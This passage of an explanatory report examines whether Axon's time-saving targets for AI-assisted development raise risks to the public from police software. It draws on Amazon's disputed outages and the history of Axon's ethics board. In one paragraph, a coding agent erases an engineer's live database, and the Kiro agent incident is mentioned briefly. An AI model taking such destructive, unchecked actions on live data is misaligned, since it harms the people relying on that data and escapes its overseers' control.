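It could, but the evidence is indirect and comes from how such targets work and from failures at other companies. Kell mentioned the targets alongside errors that officers found in Form One, but those errors have no known connection to the targets or to AI-written code. Outsiders would struggle to trace any link, because only Axon's records could show whether an AI agent wrote the faulty code and how closely anyone reviewed it.

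Development speed can't explain most of the criticism of Axon. The company chose not to keep Draft One's original drafts, and an officer who looks up a girlfriend's car is misusing a working number plate reader. Faster development matters mainly for faults that a slower team would have found before release.

### From saved hours to public risk

The argument has four steps:

1. Axon's targets reward squads for doing the same work with less time or money.
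2. Reviewing and testing code takes human time, so a squad can save hours by doing less of it.
3. When a police product fails, much of the harm falls on people who didn't choose it, such as drivers, suspects and 911 callers.
4. The targets may therefore shift risk from Axon to the public.

Axon's squads would be under pressure to work quickly even without the targets, because customers of the AI Era Plan expect a steady supply of new tools. The targets also reward speed, and the stock pool gives staff a personal financial reason to work faster.

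Checking also takes human time, and some companies seem to be skimping on it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reported on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with mission-critical software. Of these leaders, 81% said their companies had experienced an outage or similar incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also said that 35% of AI-generated code went live before their engineers fully understood it.

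This is weak evidence, partly because Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools. A large company may change its software thousands of times in six months, so a single AI-linked incident shows little about how often AI code fails, and the article gives no matching figure for human code. At the company that doubled its pull requests, human review became rarer but engineers didn't revert a larger share of changes. Less human review can therefore be safe, at least as far as anyone has measured. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, says in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) that a rise in output is easy to measure but its later consequences are not. A squad with a compression target has the same difficulty, and it also has a financial reason not to look for those consequences.

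The strongest part of the argument is about who gets hurt. A shopper who can't check out can try again in an hour, but a driver can't undo a police stop caused by a misread plate. Police departments will complain about some faults, such as lost recordings, because they can lose a case as a result. Axon also has its own reasons to be careful, and Axon (2026) warned investors about product liability and wrongful death claims. But a department is less likely to notice a fault that hurts only other people, such as a sentence in a draft report that makes a suspect sound guiltier.

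The possible harm varies a lot between products. These are hypothetical faults:

| Product | Possible fault | Who suffers | Who could catch it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon 911 | A call doesn't reach a dispatcher | The caller | Probably nobody |
| Axon Evidence | Part of a recording disappears | A defendant or victim | Perhaps a lawyer, months later |
| Plate reader | The software misreads a plate | A driver | An officer who compares the picture |
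| Draft One | The draft contains a false detail | The person it describes | The officer who signs it |

More software can also mean more faults, even if everyone works just as carefully. If a squad makes 300 changes a year and one in 100 is faulty, it releases three faults. If each change then takes 25% less time, the squad can make 400 changes and release four faults. To keep the number at three, it would have to cut its fault rate by a quarter. Honeycomb had this problem: its total incidents rose much faster than its incidents per code change.

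The targets probably increase the risk to the public unless Axon's checks improve as its output grows. The size of the increase is unknown and could be small.

### Did AI cause Amazon's outages?

Amazon offers the best-documented case from 2026, though the details are disputed. In early March, some customers couldn't check out or see prices on its website and app. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking service Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Amazon blamed a software deployment.

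The Financial Times then obtained internal documents for a meeting about recent outages. One version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that began in the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that someone deleted those words before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI. It blamed the engineer's mistake and its own systems for letting the mistake spread too far.

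The deletion could have been an honest correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon sells AI coding tools and was pushing its engineers to use them, so it has an interest in playing down AI's part. But its explanation is specific, and the company says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. The safest conclusion is only that an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool in one of the incidents, though Amazon doesn't accept that this makes AI a cause.

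The Financial Times reported that Amazon's Dave Treadwell planned to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any such requirement and says only that it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

Axon could easily have a similar accident, because some of its products stay on the market for a decade or more, long enough for their documentation to go out of date. An agent that reads an old page about a camera may give a confident wrong answer, and a rushed engineer may not check it. Counting AI-written code would not reveal this kind of failure, because a person made the change.

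In an earlier incident, in December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes, according to the Financial Times. Amazon called the disruption limited and blamed a badly configured access role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool, GeekWire reported. That may be right, but an agent with too much access can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

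Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, learned this while using Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as disposable, and it erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support. He told Nolan that he still found AI assistants useful, but he had let the agent make and carry out changes without the checks that should have prevented the deletion. A company that stores police evidence could take the obvious precaution of never letting an agent delete live records on its own.

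### What checks does Axon have?

On Axon's May 2026 earnings call, Smith said the company builds AI "carefully, deliberately" and has the hard conversations before release. Axon cites its bias tests, trials with selected police departments, human approval of AI output, and its outside advisory council.

The bias test that Kunins described for Draft One found a problem, but such tests check only for bias. A model could pass one and still invent a detail.

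Early trials can find errors that laboratory tests miss, such as the names and license plates that Form One got wrong in Lafayette. They help only if Axon waits for the results and acts on them. They can also expose people in the test city to an unfinished product.

Axon's face recognition trial in Edmonton has both the benefit and the drawback. *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) described it as early field research and "not a launch". Smith said Axon tunes the system to avoid wrong matches, even if it misses some people on the watch list, and that a person will verify every match. Axon discards any face that doesn't resemble someone on the list. Barry Friedman, who chaired Axon's former ethics board, told the Associated Press that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting, the Daily Herald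 reported. Smith's precautions seem sensible for a trial, but people who walk past the cameras can't opt out.

Most of Axon's AI products rely on human approval. For example, officers sign Draft One reports and review plate alerts. An officer who has time to look can catch a visible error, but if a bug stops a plate reader from reporting a kidnapper's car, there is no alert to review. Axon has to find that sort of fault itself through testing, which a development team under pressure may be tempted to shorten.

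### Why the first ethics board resigned

The outside council replaced Axon's AI Ethics Board, which broke up publicly. Axon (2018) set up the board in April 2018 to advise on AI products, particularly their effect on communities. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited the board with keeping face recognition off Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They had also urged Axon to treat the community, rather than the police, as its ultimate customer.

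In May 2022, the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where a drone might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, about a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan: to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. The board's former members wrote in the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* that the board had never evaluated that use. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

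Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, objecting to Axon rushing ahead and bypassing its commitment to consult them. They accepted that they were "advisory only" and that the company had rejected their advice before.

Axon paused the plan. Smith said it was unfortunate that members had left before he could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. But in 2023 Axon still described weapons on robots as a longer-term possibility, and it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September, it told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale and would need to do substantial ethical work first.

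The dispute came long before Kunins described the 10% rule, and it was about what Axon should build rather than how well its engineers had tested it. It is still relevant because Axon's leaders skipped their own review process when they were in a hurry. The members' vote didn't stop the announcement, but their public resignation at least contributed to a pause.

### Can the new council stop a release?

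Axon (2022) announced that it had formed the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in the United States in September 2022 and added a British branch the next month. Kunins described the council to Kell as an independent third party.

A November 2024 version of Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists eight American and seven British members, though some may have left since. They include:

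- Desmond Patton, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies youth violence and social media
- Sean Walton, a civil rights lawyer
- Bertha Purnell, a former nurse who became a community advocate after gun violence killed her son
- Giles Herdale, who co-chairs a British panel on digital ethics in policing.

Several council members have been in prison or worked with prisoners, so they know people who have been subject to policing. That experience could help Axon spot an unfair product that its engineers would think harmless. But none of the 15 biographies mentions a career in software engineering or testing. The council is therefore better able to question whether Axon should build a feature than to find a bug in it.

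The council also reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year". If squads release a third more features and the council reviews the same number, the share it reviews falls by a quarter. An early review also can't catch a fault that an agent introduces just before launch.

The council publishes little. In 2023, The Markup found no public reports or operating principles on its website. An Axon executive vice president led the council, and the company declined to make members available for interviews. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's site by September 2023. Axon later posted a year-end report for 2023 there.

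Axon doesn't appear to have given the council power to stop a release. It told shareholders in 2026 that the council gives the board of directors "insight" and helps with training and product reviews. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that opposed the Taser drones, complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice.

There is a reasonable case for letting outsiders advise without a veto. Product School's *Axon CPTO on Building AI for Law Enforcement* (2026) describes how Axon puts outside activists and researchers into product squads as a source of design ideas rather than a compliance step. A design is easier to change before anyone has built it, and engineers may listen more to a colleague than to an inspector. But the squad has a compression target, and hours spent discussing an objection could reduce its time savings. An adviser who can't delay a launch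 depends on the squad being willing to spend that time.

### Could faster work make the products safer?

Coding agents can also write tests that engineers would otherwise skip, look for security holes and prepare repairs. Speed is valuable when a product is already hurting people. Suppose a bug in a city's plate readers causes ten wrongful stops a week. If Axon repairs it in one week instead of four, it prevents 30 wrongful stops.

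Axon may gain most in security, because criminals can use AI to search its software for flaws whether or not its own engineers do. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the current rush of repairs to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He told Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, that he expects the number of flaws to fall once companies have fixed the underlying problems.

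Repairs can also cause failures. In November 2026, botched security patches contributed to outages at American banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, according to a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner. AI had found flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that one Anthropic model had exposed. Steinhauer said teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers may exploit a known flaw before it is fixed.

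This kind of accident can happen without AI. That same month, Microsoft's office services failed for about a day and American aviation authorities stopped all departures for more than four hours. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* traced both failures to routine changes that existing safeguards didn't catch, with no known link to AI. A company that makes more changes needs better safeguards, whether people or AI write the code.

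An agent that misinterprets a requirement can also repeat the error in the tests it writes. If its code keeps license plate records for 30 days when a city's limit is seven, its test may check for 30 days too, and the code will pass. Loker described AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about his company's system and would have crashed its database. Someone who knows the rules has to check that the tests match them. This is harder at Axon, where few engineers have handled evidence or answered an emergency call.

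Agents are therefore most likely to make Axon's products safer if squads spend some of the hours they save on checking. The compression target discourages this if the hours spent checking count against the squad, so Axon could exclude them from the target. It could also treat repairs differently from new features. A fix for a fault that causes wrongful stops is worth rushing, with a quick way to reverse it if it fails. A new Draft One feature can usually wait another month for testing, because officers can write their reports without it.
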